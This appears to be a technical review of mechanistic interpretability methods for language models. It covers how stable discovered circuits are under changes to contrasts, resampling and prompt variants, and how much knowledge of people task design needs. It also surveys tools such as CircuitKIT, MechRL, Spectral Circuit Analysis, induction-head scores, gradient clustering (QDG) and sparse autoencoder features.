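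To create a contrast, a researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its words, but must then decide how much to add. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried nine amounts between 0.01 and 5 on GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the amount, and their consistency from run to run varied most at around 0.2. Méloux and colleagues describe each amount as a different experimental question, since small and large disturbances may travel through different components. That is reasonable, but few people who ask how a model compares two years have a particular noise level in mind.

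How much the replacement value matters also depends on the task. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, Méloux and colleagues switched from average activations to activations from the corrupted prompt and kept the rest of the method the same. The circuits found with the two replacement values had a Jaccard index of 0.57 on the Greater-Than task about years and 0.96 on subject–verb agreement.

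### How much circuits vary when the task stays the same

The same study found Jaccard indices close to 0.57 even when the task and contrast stayed the same. Méloux and colleagues took the prompts for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement and built 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling. They drew prompts at random from the original set and put each one back before the next draw, so some prompts occurred several times and others dropped out. They then ran the full discovery procedure, normally EAP-IG, on each dataset in three small models. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

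New prompts gave more stable results than resampled old ones. The average index was 0.79 with fresh datasets from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular edges. The difference may also arise because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The paraphrase average also excludes subject–verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

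Part of the instability comes from the subject model and part from the approximation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect by actually patching it, and found that the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With EAP's gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over a limited number of prompts is therefore an unreliable way to decide which edges belong in the circuit.

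These circuits were often poor. In the bootstrap runs, the circuit's top prediction differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. Better circuits may be more stable, but Rai and colleagues kept far more edges and found a similar baseline. When they split one dataset into two halves and ran EAP-IG on each, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 73% of their edges. This is far above chance, since two random selections of the same size would have an index of 0.026. But if two halves of the same dataset only reach 0.58, an index of 0.55 between circuits for two different sets of prompts is hardly evidence that the prompts made a difference.

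### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues ran the largest test of how circuits change when the prompts change but the task supposedly stays the same. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and must then name the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it sees a repeating list of names and must supply the next one.

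They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, which changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter but kept the rule for the correct answer. For instance, some IOI prompts had three people instead of two, and others used "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 unseen prompts from its own variant and from others. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each model only on tasks it performs reasonably well.

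They then compared 136 pairs of variants that differ in a single respect. They tested each variant's circuit on the other variant and measured how far it fell short of the circuit found there. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the differences that resampling the test prompts would normally produce.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
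|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 succeeded. Entity binding supplies three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

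Some circuits are much less faithful on prompt variants other than the one they were found on. In one set of prompts, each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, and the variants differ only in which object the question is about. In Qwen2.5, the circuit found on questions about the eighth object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.27 on the same eighth-object questions. Circuits also overlapped less when their objects were further apart in the list. The Jaccard index was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

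Even changing the order of two names can change the circuit found. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found one IOI circuit on prompts that mention the eventual answer first and another on prompts that mention it second. On the second kind of prompt, the first circuit scored 0.52 and the second scored 0.85. The second circuit did work on the first kind of prompt. One-way results like this may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. In Llama, for example, the circuit for three people worked well on two-person prompts, but the circuit for two people scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit.

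Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs come from changing names to letters in IOI, which failed both ways in every model. Another, in Llama, compares IOI prompts with three people to IOI prompts with an extra sentence. The other three involve questions about the last object in the list. Not all of these failures are large. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, where the home circuit scored 0.98. The gap of 5.9 points counts as a failure because it is just above the noise threshold of 5.3.

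When noise is low, a borrowed circuit can fail the test because of a small shortfall. No borrowed circuit fell more than about three points short, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way for this reason. A borrowed circuit also passes if it overshoots. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, so it passed despite behaving quite unlike the full model. The count of 43 two-way transfers therefore doesn't mean that 43 pairs of variants share a mechanism, and the other 93 pairs don't necessarily all involve different mechanisms.

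The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's prompts. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. The circuits for symbolic addition ("10 + 50 =") and addition in words had an index of only 0.35, but each worked almost perfectly on the other's prompts.

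An earlier study of IOI found less change. Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on prompt variants that the algorithm attributed to the circuit should not be able to handle. They found that the model reused all the circuit's components and only added some input edges. The two results can be reconciled because Rai and colleagues scored connections, and a circuit can keep the same heads while the connections that matter between them change.

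### One circuit for two tasks

If different prompts can use different mechanisms, a dataset may involve several mechanisms without anyone noticing. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In Llama, the addition circuit was useless for entity binding, scoring −0.17, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. When they ran EAP-IG on a dataset split evenly between the two tasks, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits found on each task separately.

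The mixed circuit is largely the union of the two dedicated circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with plain EAP. One exception was this same pair, addition and entity binding, where EAP's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it covered essentially only addition. Real patching, which was feasible only for GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern as EAP-IG on the single mixture tested. The mixture also doesn't need to be balanced. When IOI made up 30% of a GPT-2 dataset and sequence completion the rest, the single circuit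 was already 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated circuit.

High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the model handles the whole dataset in one way. Researchers in ordinary circuit studies don't mix tasks on purpose, but what they consider a single task may include prompts that the model handles differently.

### Circuits for single prompts

Taken to its limit, this suggests finding a separate circuit for every prompt. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study of IOI by Franco and colleagues, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. That study also found several circuits for the task, and it recommends working with prompt-specific and representative circuits.

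Circuits found from a single prompt contain noise that averaging over many prompts is meant to remove. Wu and Barez found that 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, each found from one IOI prompt, recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. They also noticed that when the circuit from one prompt failed, a circuit found from a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original prompt.

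For each question, Wu and Barez generate nine paraphrases, find a circuit for each of the ten wordings, and keep the one that works best on the original question. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached about 0.6 on a version of faithfulness that penalises overshooting the full model's performance as well as falling short of it. Circuits found from the original wording alone needed about half of all the edges to do as well. The ten circuits seem more like noisy attempts to find one mechanism than like ten different mechanisms. They compare the search to a lottery and attribute the noise to errors in the gradients and to scoring edges one at a time.

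Circuits found from different prompts share some edges. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the dataset, one from the prompt itself, and five from other IOI prompts that served as paraphrases. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt.

How stable a circuit looks also depends on the size of its components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models by taking the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, 88.6% of the components in a typical example's circuit were also in the task's circuit. When they were single MLP neurons, the figure was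 3.9%.

The coarse circuits are consistent partly because they are generic. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, and the same difference was 29.4 points. So a researcher who works with heads and layers may conclude that a circuit is robust to changes of prompt when it mostly contains components that the model needs for every task, while one who works with neurons may conclude that hardly anything carries over from one example to the next.

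### Is this a defect, or a different question each time?

One interpretation of these results is that circuit discovery doesn't work very well, because if small changes in the procedure produce different circuits, the circuits reflect the procedure as much as the subject model. Another is that the circuits should differ, because each contrast is used to answer a different question.

The second view is clearly right about the contrast when we can state the question each contrast is meant to answer. Zero ablation tests for everything the Tracr program needs to run, while resampling tests only for what changes from list to list. All three algorithms scored perfectly with resampling when the grading also counted only what changes. Relabelling the options and replacing the question also isolate different steps that a researcher might reasonably want to study separately.

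But this defence has limits, because many of the changes don't alter the question a researcher is asking. Researchers mean the same thing by "the IOI circuit" whether they average over seven ABC sentences per template or more, and whether they average before or after dividing. Bootstrap resampling also leaves the question unchanged, so a Jaccard index of 0.56 must reflect an unstable method.

The strongest evidence of a defect comes from Li and Subramani, who gave two algorithms, EAP-IG and RelP, the same prompts, contrasts and tasks. The two algorithms' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the level of heads and layers, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of algorithm thus made more difference than the choice of task. It is not obvious how the algorithms could be measuring different things, since both are meant to estimate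 how much each component matters.

The differences between prompts also need a third explanation, that the subject model really does process them differently. Rai and colleagues favour this explanation, and it is convincing for some of their results. They repeated the search on IOI in GPT-2 small with real patching instead of gradient estimates. On letters, the circuit for names scored 0.62 and the circuit for letters scored 0.90. On names, the circuit for letters scored 0.65 and the circuit for names scored 0.94. The effect of name order also persisted. Gradient errors cannot explain these failures, and neither can differences in the kind of contrast, which was the same for all the prompts.

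Where this explanation holds, the method correctly finds edges that matter for the prompts it received, and the error is mainly that a person then describes them as the circuit for a broader task. For most of the 86 one-way pairs, though, the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Rai and colleagues note that another 2026 study, by Chen and colleagues, found several circuits with little overlap that could each support the same task. Two circuits can therefore differ in structure, and perhaps in how well they transfer, because the search happened to pick different edges from a model that has more edges than the task needs.

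Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuit varies under resampling and how it changes with the contrast. Reporting both would make it easier to tell whether two contrasts measure different things. If their circuits differ no more than circuits from two resamples of the same data, there is no need to suppose that they do. If the circuits differ much more, researchers should be able to identify what the second contrast leaves in place that the first removes.

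### Why sequence completion held up

Sequence completion was the only task where all nine pairs, three in each model, transferred both ways. It is also the task closest to a pure algorithm and the standard one for studying induction heads. One might conclude that circuits for algorithms are stable and that circuits involving names, gifts and boxes are not.

The result supports part of this. The three variants differ in how much of the preceding text the model has to match before it can tell which name comes next. Circuits found on any one variant worked on the other two, even though their edges overlapped no more than those of circuits for other tasks. In Llama, two of them had a Jaccard index of only 0.40. The circuits seem to be more alike in what they do than in exactly which edges they contain.

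But Rai and colleagues varied only length. They write that any change of syntax or subject matter would break the repetition, which seems wrong for subject matter. Their example sequences consist of first names, such as "David Mary John Sam Rachel", but numbers or random tokens could repeat in the same way. Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads uses random tokens for this reason. IOI and entity binding were tested on a wider range of changes, including 17 variants for entity binding alone, so they had more chances to fail.

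IOI also has a simple rule, and replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" doesn't change it. Yet in all three models, the circuit found on either version failed to transfer to the other. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the letter version also repeats "Person" before every letter, which gives the model extra matches to deal with. Still, it shows that a task with a simple rule need not have one circuit that works for any content. The circuit for sequence completion also doesn't carry over to tasks that use similar parts. In GPT-2 small it scored −0.47 on IOI, although Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains induction heads.

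## Which parts of a task design need knowledge of people, and can software supply them?

Designing a circuit-discovery task can take a lot of knowledge about people or almost none. A researcher can test whether a model can repeat a sequence while knowing very little about human life, but testing whether it refuses harmful requests requires some idea of what people might do with the answers.

Learning a convention of text is different from modelling a person's mind, which means representing what they believe, want or intend. English writers usually put the start year of an event before the end year, and a program could learn this by counting how often each order occurs, without representing why people write that way. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model also covers people's behaviour. Writing is behaviour, so a long enough list of conventions would begin to count as a human model,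 but a program that had learned only how people write years could predict very little else about them.

### Published tasks, from most to least knowledge of people

The table ranks nine tasks by how much a designer must know about people. The ranking is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably swap places. The refusal task comes from Seth and colleagues. Haklay and colleagues took the doctor and the nurse from WinoBias, a benchmark of gender bias. Most of the other examples come from Zhang and colleagues, who describe the data for each task.

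| Task | Prompt and answer | Contrast | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful request; refuse | A harmless request | What people might do with an answer |
| WinoBias | "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them"; "she" is the doctor | An average over four kinds of prompt | Why someone gives apples away, and which jobs people associate with women |
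| Gender bias | "The photographer wished that"; she | "The man wished that" | Which jobs people associate with women |
| Gendered pronoun | "After the long meeting, Ronald said that"; he | "Amy" for "Ronald" | Which first names usually belong to men |
| IOI | "… John gave a drink to"; Mary | Three unrelated names | First names, giving and receiving, English grammar |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The author"; is | "The authors" | English grammar |
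| Greater-Than | "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17"; above 60 | 1701 for 1760 | How people write years |
| Addition | "10 + 50 ="; 60 | For example, other numbers | Decimal notation |
| Repeated random tokens | A random sequence, then its beginning again; the next token | The same tokens shuffled | Almost nothing |

Only the first two tasks clearly require a model of somebody's mind. To decide that "she" is the doctor, the designer has to work out why a person would offer apples to someone else. The gender-bias task, whose "correct" answer is the stereotype, needs facts about what people believe, but counting the pronouns near job titles would probably give a similar list of stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues' data lists photographer as a stereotypically female job, which many people would dispute.

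For IOI, the designer must recognise first names and know that English normally uses "himself" when someone gives something to himself. Greater-Than relies on years counting upwards, which is true of AD years such as 1760 but not of years BC. Addition requires knowing only what ten digits and two symbols mean.

Some parts of a task need less of this knowledge than others. The metric needs the least, because KL divergence works without a list of answers. Metrics that compare particular answers do need a list, which for one version of subject–verb agreement contains about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs. Correct answers are also unnecessary in some cases. One of Haklay and colleagues' tests uses the full model's top prediction instead, and counts a circuit as right if its own top prediction matches. The behaviour, the template and the contrast are harder to replace.

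Designing a task can also require more knowledge of people than its circuit contains. Zhang and colleagues used a second version of Greater-Than about prices, such as "The price of that table ranges from $ 1165 to $ 11". Someone writing this version has to know how shops and buyers describe prices. The same two attention heads in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference in both versions, by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices, but in none of the other ten tasks. The heads seem to compare numbers regardless of what the numbers represent.

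### The repeated-random-token test

A program can generate the whole random-token test. Suppose it draws four tokens, "kov", "lamp", "37" and "ette", and writes them twice:

kov lamp 37 ette kov lamp 37 ette

At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones. When an induction head reaches the second "kov", at position 5, it should put most of its weight on "lamp" at position 2, because "lamp" followed "kov" the first time. The target is always three places back, one less than the length of the sequence. For a hypothetical head, the weights might be:

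| Current position and token | Target | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5, kov | 2, lamp | 0.9 |
| 6, lamp | 3, 37 | 0.8 |
| 7, 37 | 4, ette | 0.9 |
| 8, ette | 5, kov | 0.6 |

The induction score is the average weight on the target, here 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. For a sequence of n tokens that occurs twice, it is

score = (1/n) Σ A(t, t − n + 1), for t = n + 1 to 2n

where A(t, s) is the weight that the head at position t puts on position s. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 0. One that spreads its weight evenly scores about 0.16 on this short sequence and about 0.014 when n is 50.

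In *FlexModel*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) used essentially this method with 50 random tokens on LLaMA-2-70B and found likely induction heads in its middle layers. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens, repeated the sequence four times and averaged over ten examples. The score measures only where a head attends, so they used a separate copying test to check the head's effect on the logits.

Software can also create the contrast, for example by shuffling tokens, which requires no knowledge of what they mean. A LessWrong post on how induction heads actually work in transformers compares sequences in which token B follows token A with versions in which all tokens except the last are shuffled. For instance, "kov lamp 37 ette kov" might become "37 kov ette lamp kov". The second version still contains an earlier "kov", but "lamp" no longer follows it. A component that detects only that "kov"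 has occurred before would respond to both versions, so this contrast would tend to miss it.

The test does require some knowledge of the subject model. Olsson and colleagues left out the most common and least common tokens and put a start-of-sequence token at the front. They note that without the start token, some heads that match repeated text in real documents would score abnormally low. They omitted it from the copying test by mistake.

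### Who thought of testing for repetition?

A researcher who repeats a sequence of random tokens is testing the hypothesis that some heads look for an earlier copy of the current token. If the sequence never repeated, an induction head would have nothing to match, and the researcher could run millions of random tokens through the model without noticing what the head does. If the second half were instead the first half reversed or sorted, the sequence would test for a different rule.

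People came up with this hypothesis after studying small models. In two-layer models, Olsson and colleagues had noticed behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and they called the heads involved induction heads. They defined the term precisely later, to look for such heads in larger models. Readers also know that names and phrases recur in a text, which may have made repetition an obvious thing to try.

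Still, people can form hypotheses that aren't about people. A program that listed rules for sequences from simplest to most complex would list repetition early, without any knowledge of names or stories. It would also list a great many rules that no model uses, so it would need a way to choose among them.

Random tokens are also less useful for studying looser patterns. Olsson and colleagues used translation and a puzzle made of months, animals, colours and fruit to test whether the same heads do more than literal copying. Such tests work only if the designer knows which words belong together.

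### Which choices can software take over?

Researchers have tried to automate or remove several of the inputs, but each attempt leaves most of the task design to a person.

| Method | What a person no longer has to do | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitKIT (Seth and colleagues) | Write the corrupted prompts | Behaviour, clean prompts, answers, kind of alteration, metric |
| Automatic position labels (Haklay and colleagues) | Label the parts of each sentence | Behaviour, prompts, contrast, metric |
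| *MechRL* | Run a new search and set a cut-off for each behaviour | Behaviour, prompts, contrast, metric |
| Spectral Circuit Analysis (Zhang and colleagues) | Supply corrupted prompts for the search | Behaviour, prompts, answers, metric, what counts as a paraphrase |

### Generated contrasts

CircuitKIT can generate the corrupted half of a pair when the user has only the clean half. One strategy, entity swap, finds a named person or place and replaces it with another of the same type, so "The capital of France is" might become "The capital of Spain is". Token swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, and role swap reverses who did what to whom.

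These strategies rely on language software that people trained on text annotated with categories such as "person" and "verb". The software supplies very little knowledge of people. It can recognise "Mary" as a person's name, but it has no representation of what Mary might want.

Before the search, CircuitKIT runs eight core checks on the dataset and grades it green, yellow or red. The checks include whether the two prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the subject model answers correctly often enough. They can reject an unusable pair, but the researcher must still choose between usable ones. In the IOI sentence, an entity swap could replace either "Mary" or the second "John". Replacing "Mary" changes the correct answer and leaves the repetition in place, while replacing the second "John" removes the repetition. Both pairs might pass, but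 they isolate different steps of the computation, and only the researcher knows which step they want to study.

The generated contrasts are also weakest for the tasks that need the most knowledge of people. Seth and colleagues warn that their strategies may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts, and recommend that users write the corrupted versions themselves. In their refusal experiment, the software discarded 69 of 334 pairs because the two prompts didn't line up token by token, so the way the model divides text into tokens helped determine which requests represented "refusal".

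A user can avoid the contrast by using one of CircuitKIT's two clean-only algorithms, but this may change the circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one of them, CD-T, found a circuit that scored 0.89 when the rest of the model received corrupted activations and 1.00 when the rest was set to zero. Its fifteen top-ranked components included all twelve of the model's MLP layers and none of the fifteen heads on a reference list drawn from Wang and colleagues' circuit. EAP and its variants, which use a contrast, found nine or ten of those heads. Perhaps CD-T ranks the MLP layers highly because the model needs them for any sentence, and there is no ABC sentence to cancel them out. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the result.

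### Position labels from a language model

To label the parts of each sentence, Haklay and colleagues gave samples of a dataset to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. Claude proposed a list of roles, such as the subject and the start year, and then assigned every token to a role. If the list did not fit at least 80% of the sample, the program tried again. Two other models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, did not apply the labels reliably enough to use.

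On the Greater-Than task, Claude labelled the start year as a single unit, which is how most people would read it. The human-designed labels separated the first two digits from the last two, and the task depends on the last two. The circuits based on Claude's labels were less faithful than those based on the human-designed labels at small sizes, but more faithful at larger ones.

Haklay and colleagues then also gave Claude gradient-based measurements of which tokens most affected the subject model's output. This time Claude split the year as the human designers had. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic labels led to slightly more faithful circuits than the human labels, which researchers had originally developed for GPT-2 small. Measurements of the subject model therefore supplied some of the information that would otherwise have to come from an expert. But a person had chosen the metric used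 to compute the gradients.

### A search that receives no text

The part of the process that *MechRL* automates needs no knowledge of people. For each candidate edge, the learned program receives an attribution score, the layers and types of the two components, and a few similar facts about the network, but no words. Knowledge of names or grammar can reach it only through the attribution scores, which EAP-IG calculates from clean and corrupted prompts.

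This was enough for it to handle unfamiliar tasks. After training only on variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation, it found a circuit for prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he". The circuit contained all seven components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. However, the search was less efficient than existing methods. Even with some extra training on each new task, the method found larger circuits than ACDC did on nine of the ten tasks compared.

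Induction was not among the tasks. The program can handle only 3,000 edges at a time, and finding a faithful circuit for induction in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges, roughly half of those in the model. A circuit can therefore be hard to isolate even when designing the task takes almost no knowledge of people.

### Paraphrases in place of corrupted prompts

Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), the paraphrase-based method of Zhang and colleagues, has three steps:

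1. Take 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, calculate how the task's loss would change with each of the model's weights, and average the five results.
2. Group the weights by layer and by type, attention or MLP. In each group, use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to find the few directions that account for most of the gradients across examples.
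3. Score each component by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its group point the same way.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, which is as good a result as EAP-IG's.

The loss in step 1 usually compares two answers, such as "Mary" and "John", so the metric still uses a contrast even though the prompts no longer do.

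Somebody also has to decide which differences between the paraphrases don't matter, because SCA treats them all as noise. Zhang and colleagues wrote detailed rules for this. For example, paraphrases for the gender tasks may not add gendered words, and those about professions may not add the names of professions. Another rule bans words that introduce an outside source, such as "biographer" or "archive". Yet the settings for their subject–verb agreement sentences include a biographer's account and an archival note, so even careful researchers can be inconsistent about what is irrelevant to a task.

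### The language model's own knowledge of people

Claude drafted the paraphrase templates and the scripts that check them, and Zhang and colleagues then inspected every template and edited or rejected the bad ones. Claude could do the drafting because it had learned from human writing. This required recognising that "handed a drink to" can replace "gave a drink to", and that adding "by all accounts" to a sentence about a photographer doesn't indicate the photographer's gender.

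When a language model writes the prompts, the researcher needs to supply less knowledge of people, but the whole process may use more of it. A model like Claude has learned to predict what people write about their jobs, families, motives and quarrels, so it contains a far richer model of people than a program that picks out names. The same is true when a language model labels the parts of a sentence, as one did for Haklay and colleagues.

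Today's language models could also propose the behaviour, the contrast and the metric. Software would then supply every input, but an interpreter that relied on such a model would still depend on human models. A random-number generator and a shuffling routine can write the prompts for the random-token test, but the program still needs a basis for testing repetition before all other possible rules.

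## Can tasks be found by grouping inputs the model handles alike?

A researcher can start with ordinary text and group the subject model's predictions by how the model makes them, instead of thinking up rules and testing them one at a time. Each group then replaces a task that someone would otherwise have to name. Because the mechanisms are not yet known, researchers usually take similar gradients or attribution scores as a sign that two predictions share one.

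The gradient here is the gradient of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For one token in one context, it lists how fast the loss would change with each of the model's weights. Weights that play no part in the prediction have entries near zero. If two predictions rely on the same weights in the same way, their gradients should point in roughly the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used similar gradients in Spectral Circuit Analysis, but they had already decided which sentences to group as paraphrases.

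### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) while trying to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They conjectured that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a model either has each one or doesn't. A quantum might be a single fact or a small algorithm. If models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies fall off in a regular way, many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

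To look for quanta in a real model, they devised Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG):

1. Choose tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently, and calculate the gradient of the loss for each one.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of tokens, multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up the products. The result is the cosine similarity, c, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
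4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of open language models made for research. From The Pile, a large public collection of text, they took 10,000 tokens to which the model had given a probability above about 90%, and divided them into 400 clusters. They used only the weights in the attention and MLP layers, because the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back might reflect which words are involved more than the computation.

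The correct answer is whatever comes next in the text. Nobody had to write a prompt, a list of answers or a corrupted version.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has only two weights, so that each gradient is a pair of numbers.

| Token | Context | Gradient | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "4" | "1, 2, 3," | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B: "9" | "Chapter 7, Chapter 8, Chapter" | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
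| C: "time" | "Once upon a" | (−3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

For A and B, the cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The gradients are about 16° apart, and their angular similarity is 0.91. For A and C, the cosine similarity is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the gradients are at right angles and their angular similarity is 0.5. B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.28 and an angular similarity of 0.59.

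If set to produce two clusters, the algorithm would put A and B together and leave C on its own. B's gradient is twice as long as A's, but the scaling removes that difference. The algorithm never compares the tokens themselves, so it can group "4" with "9" without any information about what a number is.

### What the clusters contained

Many of the 400 clusters made sense to the researchers. One consisted of tokens that continue a numerical sequence, with many different numbers as answers. In most of the others, the predicted token was always the same, usually for a consistent reason. Michaud and colleagues also applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of the comma after openings such as "One day".

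Many clusters share an answer, which is unsurprising because backpropagation starts from the predicted token. Two predictions of "time" therefore produce much the same starting signal, even if different mechanisms led to them. Leaving out the weights of the final conversion does not remove this signal from earlier layers.

This may also explain why QDG had difficulty with induction, the best-known mechanism that works regardless of meaning. Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because early experiments suggested that QDG had trouble clustering them together. An induction head does the same thing whether it copies "ley" or "37", but it raises the score of a different token each time, which could make the gradients look unrelated.

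They also tested QDG on an artificial problem where the correct groups were known. The network received a subtask number and a string of bits, and had to compute whether the sum of the three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. Each of the 500 subtasks had its own three bits. Gradients were more alike within a subtask than between subtasks, as the method requires. But the cluster sizes did not match how often the subtasks occurred. Subtask frequency was proportional to rank to the power −1.4, while cluster size fell more slowly, with an exponent of about −1.1. Clustering can therefore distort the groups even when every input belongs to exactly one.

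### One mechanism per token

A token in ordinary text may belong to more than one group. Michaud and colleagues call it a "likely unrealistic assumption" that only one quantum is involved in predicting each token. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several, which suggests that several quanta contribute. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics. They chose confidently predicted tokens partly because these seemed more likely to be monogenic.

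In the worked example, a token that relied equally on A's mechanism and C's might have the gradient (1, 7), the sum of theirs. Its angular similarity to each is 0.75. The algorithm must still put it in a single cluster, so the result would show only one of the token's two mechanisms, or a cluster that mixes them.

Quanta may also be the wrong unit. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning might be gradual even at the finest level, in which case there would be no separate pieces to find. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the clusters QDG finds often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent although many build on one another.

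### Sparse autoencoder features

QDG outputs a set of examples but doesn't explain how the model handles them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this by searching for a circuit for each cluster. Their circuits consist of features, which are smaller units than attention heads.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation of the subject model as a sum:

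activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + a fixed offset + an error

Each v is a direction in the space of possible activations, called a feature. Each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation.

Ideally, each feature has one recognisable role. One feature, for example, responds to words related to nursing. AI researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 53, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 33. Features that the circuit search had picked out for two tasks averaged 62 for one task and 82 for the other.

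Training a sparse autoencoder requires a large amount of ordinary text, in this case about 2 billion tokens, but no task or labels. The autoencoder's features failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, so Marks and colleagues kept these errors in the graph as extra nodes. A circuit can then include what the features miss, although those parts are hard to interpret.

### A circuit for every cluster

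Like Michaud and colleagues, Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, selected tokens that the model predicted confidently, and excluded simple copying. They tried several ways to represent each token for clustering, including gradients, activations, and estimates of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

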